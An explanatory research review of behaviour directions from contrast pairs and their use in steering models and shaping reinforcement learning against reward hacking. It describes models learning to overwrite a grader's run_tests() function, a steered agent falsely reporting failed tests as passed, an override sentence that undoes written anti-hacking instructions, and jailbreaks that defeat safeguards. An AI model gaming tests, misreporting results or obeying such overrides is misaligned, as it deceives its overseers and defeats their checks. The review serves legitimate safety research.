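# Steering Model Training with Directions Derived from a Few Written Contrast Pairs

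## What is a behaviour direction, and how can training use one?

A behaviour direction is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that represents one trait of a language model's output, such as flattery, malice or cheating on a test. Researchers estimate it by running the model on texts that show the trait and on matched texts that do not, then comparing the model's internal states. They can then use the vector to measure how strongly a new text shows the trait, and to push the model towards or away from the trait as it generates text.

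Most early work applied such vectors to finished models, but more recent work applies them during training to try to control what a model learns. This is appealing because a person can write a few example pairs before the model has misbehaved, without labelling any of its outputs. It is much less clear whether so few examples yield a vector good enough to shape training, especially reinforcement learning.

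### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the neural network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts each token from those before it. It turns every token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. The model's weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one text to the next. Its activations are the intermediate values that the layers compute, which change with every input.

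The relevant activations are in the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads from the stream by a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. The paper studies toy models with at most two layers, but large transformers share this additive structure.

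The plan explains why adding a vector to a running model can change its behaviour. Information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, so a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 20 reaches the layers above, which read it like anything else in the stream. The plan also explains why researchers look for directions rather than single coordinates. The stream has no privileged axes, because rotating it and rotating the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

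The stream has limited room, though. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, while a single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one. Many features therefore have to share the space, and their directions overlap. A push along the direction for cheating may also change other features whose directions are close to it, and nobody can tell which ones from the vector alone.

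### From pairs to a vector

A behaviour direction is derived from a set of contrast pairs. Each pair consists of two texts that match in all respects except that one shows the behaviour. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) use pairs like the following for a concept they call "shortcut". In one text, the speaker notices that a metric counts closed support tickets and plans to score well by closing tickets without fixing anything. In the other, the speaker reasons that the metric counts closures because fixing problems is the goal, and plans to fix them.

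The researcher feeds both texts to the model and records an activation for each, h⁺ for the text that shows the behaviour and h⁻ for its partner. Averaging the differences over N pairs gives the direction:

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

This equals the average h⁺ minus the average h⁻, the difference of means, so which text is paired with which does not affect the result. Writing matched texts still helps because whatever they have in common (subject, length, tone) cancels in the subtraction. Whatever differs consistently across the pairs stays in v, including differences the writer did not intend. An alternative estimate uses a principal component, the axis along which the activations or their differences vary most.

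Researchers also have to choose where to read the activation. Wu and Tang read it at the last token of each sentence, in layers between 60% and 75% of the way up the model. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) averages it over every token of a response. Its main experiments use a single layer, the twentieth of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights.

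To illustrate the whole procedure, suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and someone had written three pairs. The differences average to v = (2, 1), and the last two columns give the dot product of each activation with v.

| Pair | h⁺ | h⁻ | h⁺ − h⁻ | h⁺·v | h⁻·v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | 11 | 6 |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, −1) | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | (1, 4) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) | 6 | 1 |

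That dot product, h·v, is the projection score. Researchers treat it as a measure of how strong the behaviour is. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) scores a model's moves in economic games this way. If a new text has the activation (3, 1), its score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. The behaviour texts average 9 and the clean texts average 4, so 7 is just above the midpoint of 6.5 and can be read as a weak sign of the behaviour.

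In the table, the behaviour text outscores its partner in every pair, but no single cut-off separates the two groups, because the behaviour text of pair 3 scores 6, the same as the clean text of pair 1. A common check cannot detect this overlap because it compares each text only with its own partner. Wu and Tang used this check on 20 held-back pairs per concept and found that the behaviour text scored higher in all 20. During training, outputs have no partners, so the score has to sort outputs about different problems, and of different lengths, against one another.

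Steering and ablation use the same vector, v. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation. Here, adding v once gives (3, 1) + (2, 1) = (5, 2), which raises the score from 7 to 12. Ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v, here 7/5 of v, which leaves (0.2, −0.4) and a score of zero. This removes the model's ability to represent the trait in either direction along v. It doesn't return the text to normal, because even the clean texts in the table score above zero.

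### How training changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on a fixed set of example responses. At each token, the loss is higher the less probability the model assigned to the token that comes next. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss and uses it to adjust the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The same calculation yields an activation gradient, which shows how training would change the activations if it could do so directly.

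Most experiments on behaviour directions train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead of the full model. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product is added to W, giving W + (α/r)BA. The rank r sets how thin B and A are. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-32 adapter has 262,144, or 1.6% as many. An adapter is also easy to detach, which matters for methods that collect an unwanted behaviour in one place and then discard it.

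Reinforcement learning has no example responses to copy. The model writes its own outputs, called rollouts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high scorers more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and judges each against the others. A rollout's advantage is

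A = (r − mean) / sd

where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Every token of the rollout gets the same advantage. A positive value makes those tokens more likely, a negative one less likely. Two further terms keep the model from moving too far in a single update and from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

Four rollouts on one coding problem might each receive a reward of 1 for passing or 0 for failing, the scheme also used in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). If two pass, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one passes, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the advantages are +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing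 from the problem. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias by giving extra weight to problems on which the rollouts mostly agree.

The formula doesn't account for how a rollout earned its reward. If two of four rollouts pass, one by solving the problem and the other by tricking the grader, both get +1. If the problem is too hard for the model to solve and one of the four tricks the grader, that rollout gets +1.73, so training reinforces it more strongly than either of the first two. Earning a high reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own model cards as evidence that recent frontier models do it.

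Findings from supervised fine-tuning may not fully carry over to GRPO, because a tool that works on a fixed dataset then has to handle data that change as the model trains. *DeepSeekMath* writes both methods as one formula: the average, over some data, of a coefficient times the gradient of each token's log-probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is always 1 and the data never change. In GRPO, the coefficient depends on the advantage, so it can be negative, and the current model generates the data. A trait in a fine-tuning dataset is therefore present from the first step in a fixed amount, while a reward hack has to turn up by chance before training can reinforce it. After that, each update makes the hack more common in the next batch.

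### A coding environment with a grader the model can overwrite

Several studies share a test bed for this. In *Steering RL Training*, Ariahw, Engels and Nanda (2025) give Qwen3-4B, a small open model, medium and hard programming problems from the exercise site LeetCode. The prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer, but not that the model's code can replace this function by defining another with the same name. They count an answer as a reward hack if it passes the model's own version of the tests and fails the true ones. Before training, the model hacks or tries to in 0.09% of answers, which is roughly one attempt every four or five steps at 256 rollouts a step. Under GRPO, the model found the loophole in every run within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the hack rate, the share of evaluated outputs that exploit the loophole, was about 79%. Another 14%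 of answers were correct but still overwrote the tests. Wu and Tang built a second version for two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which ended at hack rates of 99.9% and 78.9%. Ward and colleagues use a related environment in which Qwen3-8B solves arithmetic puzzles in code and must return the test function with its solution, which lets it quietly weaken the test.

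### Where a direction can enter training

There are six places in such a training run where a direction could act.

- Preventative steering, which Grant and colleagues study, adds the vector to the activations during fine-tuning and takes it away afterwards.
- Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, the method of *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, projects unwanted directions out of the activations while the model trains.
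- An experimenter can edit the gradients, as Grant and colleagues do when they force the activation gradient's component along the direction to be positive, negative or zero.
- The projection score can reduce a rollout's reward before GRPO computes the advantages, which is what Wu and Tang propose.
- To steer the sampling, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, generate each group of rollouts at several strengths along the direction, for instance from −0.3 to 0.3, and apply the update to the unsteered model.
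- A direction could choose which weights learn, if it replaced the monitor with which Ward and colleagues flag suspect rollouts and confine their updates to an adapter that they later delete.

There is no reason to expect one vector to be equally good for steering the sampling and for scoring and sorting rollouts. For steering, adding the vector must reliably produce the behaviour, while for scoring and sorting, the vector must be usable to detect the behaviour when the model produces it unprompted. The three-pair example shows how a vector can look flawless on its own pairs and still sort rollouts badly.

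The pairs used in existing work also differ from a small set of written ones. Grant and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning and derive their vectors from responses that one model generated and another filtered. Zhang and colleagues use GRPO, but with 200 pairs per behaviour, which a stronger model produced by rewriting the trained model's answers. Wu and Tang come closest, with GRPO and short sentence pairs on subjects other than coding, but they compute each direction from 60 pairs.

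### What "reliably" would have to mean

In a GRPO run that would otherwise teach the model to hack, a direction from at most a couple of dozen written pairs can be used at any one of these six points. The question is whether the model hacks less once training is over and the direction is removed, and whether the direction is the reason.

The second half of that needs controls. The weakest is a random vector of the same length. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it barely overlaps with the directions the model uses and is easy to beat. A vector for some other trait is a harder test. Grant and colleagues run both, rescaling a random vector and a "sycophantic" one to the length of the vector under study, and Wu and Tang compare their shortcut direction with directions for verbosity, formality and code style. A placebo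 direction, made by the same recipe from pairs about an unrelated subject, is harder still. If the placebo suppresses hacking just as well, the content of the pairs doesn't explain the effect, which comes from disturbing the model or from some quirk of the environment.

One run per condition is not enough. Ariahw and colleagues report that in most of their runs with a penalty or a filter, hacking either disappeared or rose to 40–60%. If an intervention fails one time in three, a single run will look like a success two times in three, and three runs will all succeed about 30% of the time. Studies in this literature usually use three seeds (independent repeats with different random numbers). That can be enough to reveal a bad method, but three successes are only weak evidence that a method is reliable.

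The model also has to keep learning the task, since a model that writes useless code may never hack either. Ariahw and colleagues compare the model with one trained on the same problems with the loophole closed, and require that it hack no more and code no worse. Hacking and coding skill need separate measurements. Wu and Tang measure hacking when the model can overwrite the grader, and coding skill when the grader is locked, so that a hack cannot pass for a solution. For fine-tuning, Grant and colleagues check whether a defence against malicious behaviour also blocks other learning. They write all the malicious training responses in capital letters and test whether the model still learns to use capitals, as it should.

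Finally, the effect has to last. In the environment of Ariahw and colleagues, the model takes 80 steps or more to find the loophole, so a perfect result at step 60 doesn't show that an intervention works. With no intervention, the two models that Wu and Tang trained try to rewrite the tests from the start and mostly fail. They turn to honest solving between about steps 10 and 25, then go back to rewriting the tests and succeed. If training stopped at step 20, an intervention that had done nothing could appear to have worked.

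## What do representation engineering and contrastive activation addition show?

Contrastive activation addition and representation engineering helped make behaviour directions a common way to control language models. Almost all the evidence on them comes from models whose weights stay fixed. It shows that adding a vector to a model's activations can change what the model does, sometimes drastically. How far this applies to training depends on what each experiment measured.

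### Three recipes from 2023

The simplest method, activation addition, needs one pair of prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They run a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer. They then multiply the difference by a coefficient, add it to the residual stream at the start of a new prompt, and let the model continue.

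In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, a vector made from "weddings" and a blank prompt raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. The vector barely changed the model's answers to nearly 30,000 factual questions. Steering had smaller effects on toxicity and sentiment. Average toxicity fell from 0.134 to 0.112 in one model and from 0.114 to 0.108 in another. Steering raised the rate at which Llama 3 successfully continued a negative film review in a positive tone from 42% to 67%, but it made the text less fluent and less relevant to the review.

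This is the closest precedent for working from a few written pairs. Turner and colleagues tried pairs until they found some that worked, and they list others that failed. Their results show that one pair can be enough, but not that a pair written in advance usually will be.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Each pair repeats a multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one for the answer that shows the behaviour and one for the other answer. The two texts differ only in that token, which is where they take the activations. They subtract the mean activation for the other answers from the mean for the answers that show the behaviour, and add the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. Most of the questions come from a test set that people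 wrote, but GPT-4 wrote those on hallucination and refusal.

"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested seven behaviours on 50 held-back questions each. In the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction by humans) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Vectors also strengthened the effect of a prompt. An instruction to show a survival instinct raised that score from 0.35 to 0.52, and adding the survival-instinct vector raised it further to 0.78. The exception was sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where adding the vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60. Results were less consistent for free-text answers from the smaller 7-billion-weight model. GPT-4's ratings of survival instinct rose from 4.75 to 5.66 out of 10, but its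 ratings of refusal stayed at 4.6 whether the vector was added or subtracted.

Panickssery and colleagues measured the effect of steering on general knowledge with questions from the MMLU benchmark, each cut to two options so that guessing scores 0.5. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. They conclude that steering does not significantly affect general knowledge, but a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes almost half of the model's margin over guessing.

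In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) usually use a principal component instead of a mean. To find a direction for honesty, they give the model true statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, subtract the paired activations, and compute the first principal component of the differences. The component's sign is arbitrary, so they need a few more examples to decide which way means "honest". They report that 5 to 128 examples are typically enough to find a direction.

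The main test in "Representation Engineering" was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters gave the highest probability to the correct option only 31% of the time. Selecting the option whose activations had the highest projection onto a truthfulness direction raised accuracy to 59%. That direction came from five model-written examples, and five more were used to choose the layer and the sign. Adding a fixed honesty vector to the activations helped much less, raising accuracy from 31% to 34%.

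### An early method of training towards a direction

*Representation Engineering* also contains a method that changes weights, called Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA). For each text in a general instruction dataset, the frozen model processes the text with a request for a truthful answer and again with a request for an untruthful one. The difference between the two activations is a contrast vector, c, specific to that text. A LoRA adapter is then trained so that the activations under a neutral prompt, h′, match the frozen model's activations plus a push in that direction:

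loss = ‖h′ − (h + αc + βv)‖

Here h is the frozen model's activation under the neutral prompt, v is an optional fixed behaviour direction, and α and β set the strength of each. After training, the adapter produces the shift, so nothing needs to be added while the model runs. TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 31% to 42% in the smaller model and from 36% to 48% in the 13-billion-parameter model. Zou and colleagues also trained adapters against immorality and power-seeking and tested them on 30 text-based games. In the smaller model, the immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5, while the game reward hardly changed (19.5 and 19.4).

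Researchers were using a direction to train weights as early as 2023, with LoRRA. That is an easy case, though, because the adapter is trained only to match the shifted activations. No reward works against that goal, as one does when a model can score well by cheating.

### How well steering a finished model works now

The early papers tested few behaviours. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 on Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, it combined each of 20 questions with ten prompts, five meant to elicit the behaviour and five meant to elicit its opposite or neutral behaviour, which gave 200 examples. GPT-4.1 scored the outputs from 0 to 100.

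As steering strength increased, the trait peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded as the text became incoherent. Steering slightly outperformed prompting the same model for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation (71.3 against 69.4). It did much worse than prompting at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which requires knowledge as well as a disposition. Averaged over all trials, steered text was also less relevant to the question than prompted text (44 against about 80) and less coherent (49 against about 88).

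It would help to know in advance which vectors will work. Bas and Novak found that the size of the gap between positive and negative examples was no guide at all, with a correlation of −0.045 with steering success. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, got a correlation of 0.76 over 38 datasets and six models by dividing the squared gap by the scatter within each group:

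SNR = ‖v‖² / (scatter of h⁺ + scatter of h⁻)

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio, and the scatter is the variance summed over all dimensions. In the three-pair example from the previous section, v = (2, 1), so ‖v‖² is 5. The scatters are 8/3 and 4/3, which sum to 4, so the ratio is 5/4 = 1.25. If every text lay twice as far from its group's average, v would be the same, but the ratio would fall to 0.31.

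This may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, but they also measured success differently. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how fast the model's preference for one multiple-choice answer grows with steering strength, which doesn't show whether free text stays coherent. In artificial data with a known true direction, they found that estimates of that direction were more accurate when the ratio was higher (a rank correlation of 0.91). The ratio is therefore a sensible check on a new vector, but with only a few pairs the scatter is itself a rough estimate. Results also vary with which pairs go into the vector.

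A steering strength that works in one setting may be wrong in another. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered models to refuse more or less often, both in ordinary chat and as agents that call tools over several turns. For suppressing refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, Pinto estimated that half of the full effect required a strength of 17.0 in chat but only 6.2 in the agent. A strength of 10 would therefore have a weak effect in chat and a strong one in the agent. When Llama-3.1-8B was steered towards refusing, the agent instead needed a higher strength than chat (5.9 compared with 4.8), although this result was less robust. Comparing the two settings at a single strength is misleading, since in one case the effect in the agent was ten times the effect in chat at one strength and only 0.84 times at another.

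### Steering against reward hacking

Two recent studies applied steering to reward hacking in agents. Both used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with tests that an agent can pass only by cheating.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had each model write stories about 50 ordinary tasks, from tuning a piano to merging code, going well or badly. The model had to avoid emotional words and never state how the task was going. The researchers took the difference of means over 1,774 stories to get a direction they call "task badness", without using any examples of hacking.

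Steering strength is given as a fraction of the length of the residual stream vector. On one task, Qwen3.6-27B hacked in 97% of unsteered attempts. Subtracting the direction at a strength of 0.125 lowered the rate to 83%. Doubling the strength to 0.25 brought it down to 39%, a strength of 0.375 left only 10%, and at 0.5 the hacking stopped altogether. On another task, where the unsteered model hacked 41% of the time, adding the direction raised the rate to 75% at 0.125 and 87% at 0.25.

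The agent never cheated at strength 0.5, but this was because it no longer registered a problem. In 13 of 20 attempts, it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed right after receiving a message that they had failed. A standard check did not detect this, because the agent still solved the ordinary version of the task, where it is correct to believe that the tests have passed, in all 20 attempts. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore treat 0.25 as the limit of the usable range.

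At that limit they also compared other directions, each subtracted on the task with the 97% hack rate.

| Direction subtracted | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| None, or a random vector | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

The nostalgia vector achieved about a quarter of the reduction in hacking, even though nostalgia has no obvious connection with failing tests. The researchers would have missed this if they had used only a random vector for comparison. The label "task badness" is also doubtful. The researchers split that vector into a part that overlaps with 53 emotion directions and a remainder, then steered with each at equal strength. The emotional part cut hacking to 33%, while the remainder cut it only to 70%.

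Results were weaker in other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction lowered the hack rate from 18.7% to 4.0% on a different set of problems, but adding it had no clear effect. In Gemma-4-31B, steering could raise or lower the hack rate on one task but made no difference on another.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) took 108 passages that another AI model had labelled as showing Qwen3.5-27B committing to a hack. They paired each with six short sentences declining to hack, such as "I should not cheat here." With the model frozen, they used gradient descent to find a vector that makes the hacking sentence less likely and the declining ones more likely. They compared this vector with a difference of means computed from labelled passages. They also tried capping, which subtracts from an activation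 only when its projection score exceeds a threshold and so leaves most activations unchanged.

The table shows the strongest setting of each kind, judged by hack rate, with ties broken by solve rate. Every figure comes from 60 attempts, two on each of 30 tasks. The solve rate is for the original, solvable problems.

| Intervention | Hack rate | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Written instructions against hacking | 2% | 77% |
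| Difference of means, added | 0% | 77% |
| Difference of means, capped | 0% | 73% |
| Optimised vector, added | 0% | 82% |
| Optimised vector, capped | 0% | 65% |

With 60 attempts, most differences in solve rate are within the noise, as is the difference between 2% and 0%. A prompt did about as well as any vector. The case for vectors is that prompts are easier to override. One added sentence telling the model to disregard any rule that stops it from passing the tests undid most of the benefit of the written instructions. Meek and colleagues report no test of a random or placebo vector, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the reduction depends on what the vector represents.

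### Reading, causing and being specific

"The model has a direction for cheating" can mean that the direction detects cheating, that it causes cheating, or that it affects cheating and little else, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

To show that a direction can be read, a researcher has to sort new texts by their projection scores on it, ideally using texts from a setting unlike the one that produced the vector. The task badness direction only partly passes this test. In Qwen, a rise in the score during an attempt distinguished cheating from honest attempts fairly well. But 73% of honest attempts at some point reached the score that cheating attempts had when they hacked, so a fixed threshold would flag most honest attempts.

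To show that a direction causes a behaviour, researchers must change the activations and compare the results with those from no steering and from control vectors. A direction that classifies texts accurately may not affect behaviour. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for how desirable a situation is. The one from logistic regression, a standard classifier, sorted texts most accurately but had almost no effect when they steered with it. Conversely, subtracting the task badness direction in GPT-OSS reduced hacking, even though that direction did not distinguish hacking from honest failure. *Representation Engineering* also proposes removing the direction to see whether the ability disappears, which would show that the model needs the direction, and then restoring it to see whether the ability returns.

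A steering vector is specific if other vectors don't have the same effect, which the nostalgia control tests, and if it doesn't change other behaviour. The direction from Meek and colleagues did change other behaviour. When they steered towards hacking while the model wrote short stories, its characters lied more often. Steering away from hacking also made the model more likely to finish its turn and submit whatever it had, because the passages labelled as declining a hack tended to come just before a submission.

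Steering can also have side effects that appear only when someone attacks the model. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless questions, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. They included examples of proper refusals so that the vector would preserve them. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, a difference-of-means vector raised compliance with harmless questions from 84% to 92%, and the safety score on harmful requests fell only from 97% to 93%. But when they put a jailbreak, a text designed to defeat the model's safeguards, before the same requests, steering lowered the score from 55% to 27%. All five steering methods they tested lowered this score in all four models.

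### Why success with fixed weights may not carry over to training

A direction that meets all three standards in a finished model could still fail in reinforcement learning, partly because a hack rate low enough for deployment may be far too high for training. Zero hacks in 60 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. In the LeetCode environment of Ariahw, Engels and Nanda, a starting rate of 0.09% was enough for the model to learn the loophole in every GRPO run. Showing with 95% confidence that steering keeps the rate below 0.09% would take about 3,300 attempts with no hacks.

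The few remaining hacks also get more weight in training. If steering cuts the hack rate to 1% and GRPO samples 16 rollouts per problem, about one group in seven will contain a hack. If the other 15 rollouts fail, that hack gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1.73 for a single success in a group of four.

Training can also counteract the vector. Turner and colleagues describe steering vectors as "virtual bias terms", constant offsets added to the model's computation. Fixed weights can't adapt to this offset, but during training the weights can learn to cancel it, and that learned change remains if the experimenter then removes the vector. Preventative steering relies on this kind of compensation by pushing the model towards the unwanted trait during training. If the vector instead pushes away from hacking, the same process could leave the model more inclined to hack than before.

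The right strength may also change during training. For task badness, a useful strength and one that stopped the agent from registering failure differed by only a factor of two. In one of Pinto's models, moving from chat to an agent changed the effective strength by a factor of almost three, even though the weights stayed the same. A coefficient tuned before training could therefore leave the usable range unnoticed unless the experimenter measures its effect again during training.

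Some evidence suggests that directions can survive training. Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors from the base version of Llama 2 and used them to steer the chat version. The vectors still worked, especially in layers 10 to 15, despite the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in between. But that training put no particular pressure on the model to change how it represented these behaviours, whereas a run that rewards hacking and penalises the hacking direction does put pressure on the model to represent hacking differently.

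## How much depends on which pairs are written, and how many?

A set of contrast pairs can mislead in two ways. Each pair has its own quirks, which average out as the set grows. A quirk shared by every pair, called a confound, doesn't average out, and a larger set only makes it harder to notice. Fixing a confound requires writing pairs that don't all share the quirk.

Nearly all the evidence on this question comes from models whose weights stay fixed, and none comes from reinforcement learning. Most of it uses pairs that a model wrote, or one stock instruction combined with many facts.

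### Noise and confounds

Suppose that a behaviour has one true direction, v, and that the difference between the two activations in any pair is v plus some noise. Let T be the variance of that noise, summed over all dimensions. Averaging N independent pairs leaves an error with a typical length of √(T/N). In a space with thousands of dimensions this error lies almost at right angles to v, so the expected cosine between the estimate and v is roughly

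1/√(1 + T/(N‖v‖²))

Suppose ‖v‖ = 1 and T = 4, so that the noise in a single pair has twice the magnitude of the signal. Suppose also that every text showing the behaviour is longer than its partner. Each difference then also contains a vector b, which represents text length and is the same in every pair. If b has the same magnitude as v and is at right angles to it, the cosine becomes 1/√(1 + T/N + 1). Adding more pairs cannot raise it above 1/√2, or about 0.71.

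| Pairs | Length of remaining noise | Cosine with v, clean pairs | Cosine with v, length confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

With these invented numbers, five clean pairs give a better direction than any number of pairs with the length confound. The confound could also do more harm in training than in a finished model. If a projection score that partly measures length reduces the reward, the model can raise its reward by writing less, whether or not it hacks.

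### How many pairs a real direction needs

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how many pairs it takes for a direction to stabilise in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 multiple-choice pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size. For most behaviours, the subset directions had a cosine similarity with the reference above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the subsets were drawn from the same pairs used to compute the reference.

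The formula gives rough estimates for smaller sets. If a behaviour only just reaches a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs, T is about 23 times ‖v‖². The cosine would then be about 0.68 with 20 pairs and about 0.42 with five, well below the table's figures for clean pairs.

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, measured the effect of steering instead of the vector and got a similar answer. They steered two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and found little improvement on held-out multiple-choice questions beyond 80 to 100 pairs. Side effects leveled off with far fewer pairs. A vector from a single pair cut the larger model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU by 60%, compared with 9% for five pairs and 8.4% for 89. In the smaller model, one pair cut the score by 31% and five pairs caused no loss. Bas and Novak also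 varied the amount of data. For "vegan", the one persona whose results they show, vectors made from more examples could be added more strongly before the text became incoherent.

A handful of pairs may therefore be enough to avoid the worst damage, but not enough to pin the direction down.

The number of pairs can be misleading, though. Braun also compared seven ways of laying out the same questions. Two of them put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question and left the answer blank. With these layouts, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference for most behaviours, probably because the pairs repeat the same instructions and so amount to many copies of one contrast.

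These directions settled faster but didn't steer better. Averaged over all behaviours, no layout clearly outperformed the others, and under every layout about a third of the test questions moved the wrong way. Directions for the same behaviour from different layouts had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 with one another, even though each came from 250 pairs. These differences arise partly because some layouts read the activation just after an answer and others just before one, but the choice of layout changed the direction far more than sampling error would with 250 pairs.

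This is hard to reconcile with the formula's assumption that there is one true direction to find. If two almost unrelated vectors steer a behaviour about equally well, a vector with a low cosine to some reference may still be useful for steering. The problem is more serious for projection scores, because two such vectors could rank the same rollouts quite differently.

### Checking a small set before using it

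Braun found two properties of the pairs that predict how well the resulting vector will steer. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference. The other resembles the signal-to-noise ratio of Bhattarai and Alhanai, but measures the gap and the spread only along the direction:

d′ = (gap between mean scores) / √(average of the two variances)

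In the earlier three-pair example, the differences (2, 1), (3, −1) and (1, 3) have cosines of 1, 0.71 and 0.71 with their mean, so agreement is 0.80. The two groups' mean projection scores are 5 apart and each group has a variance of 4.67, so d′ is 5/√4.67, or 2.3.

Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of either measure went with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Directions for behaviours that steered well also stabilised with fewer pairs. Someone with only a few pairs can compute both measures in seconds, so they make an attractive first check.

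Both measures overstate agreement in a small set, because each pair contributes to the average it is compared with. Five differences pointing in unrelated directions would still have an average cosine of about 1/√5, or 0.45, with their own mean. With 250 pairs, the same bias is only 0.06. Comparing each pair with the mean of the others brings the expected cosine for unrelated differences down to zero. Neither measure can detect a confound. If every behaviour text is longer than its counterpart, the differences agree more closely, and the set looks better than it would without the error.

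### Answer letters and answer words

Multiple-choice pairs have a confound, since the two texts end in different letters or words. If the answer that shows the behaviour is always "A", the vector will partly mean "say A". In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) balanced the answers in 40 datasets to prevent this, then examined individual questions in two models. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Much of the variation between questions was associated with the answer format. On one dataset the model was easier to steer when the answer that showed the behaviour was "B", on another when it was "A", and there was a general tendency towards "Yes" over "No".

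This was a setback for the method, because earlier studies had mostly reported averages. Braun later found a problem of similar scale, with steering moving 3% to 50% of questions the wrong way, depending on the behaviour. Those results also suggest that rewriting the pairs doesn't solve the problem, since behaviours that steered badly with one layout tended to steer badly with the others, though not always on the same questions.

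Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, explain what balancing does and does not achieve. If the matching answer is "Yes" in some pairs and "No" in others, each pair's difference is

δᵢ = ±t + bᵢ

where t is half the difference between the activations for the two words, bᵢ is the part due to the behaviour, and the sign depends only on which word happens to match. In sets of 700 pairs, the largest gap in the cloud of differences split it exactly in half, 350 to 350, according to the answer word. The word was therefore a more obvious division among the pairs than anything about the behaviour. It cancelled in the mean because the numbers were equal. Balancing removes the word from the vector, but as Tan and colleagues found, the model may still respond to that vector more readily when the matching answer is one word and not the other.

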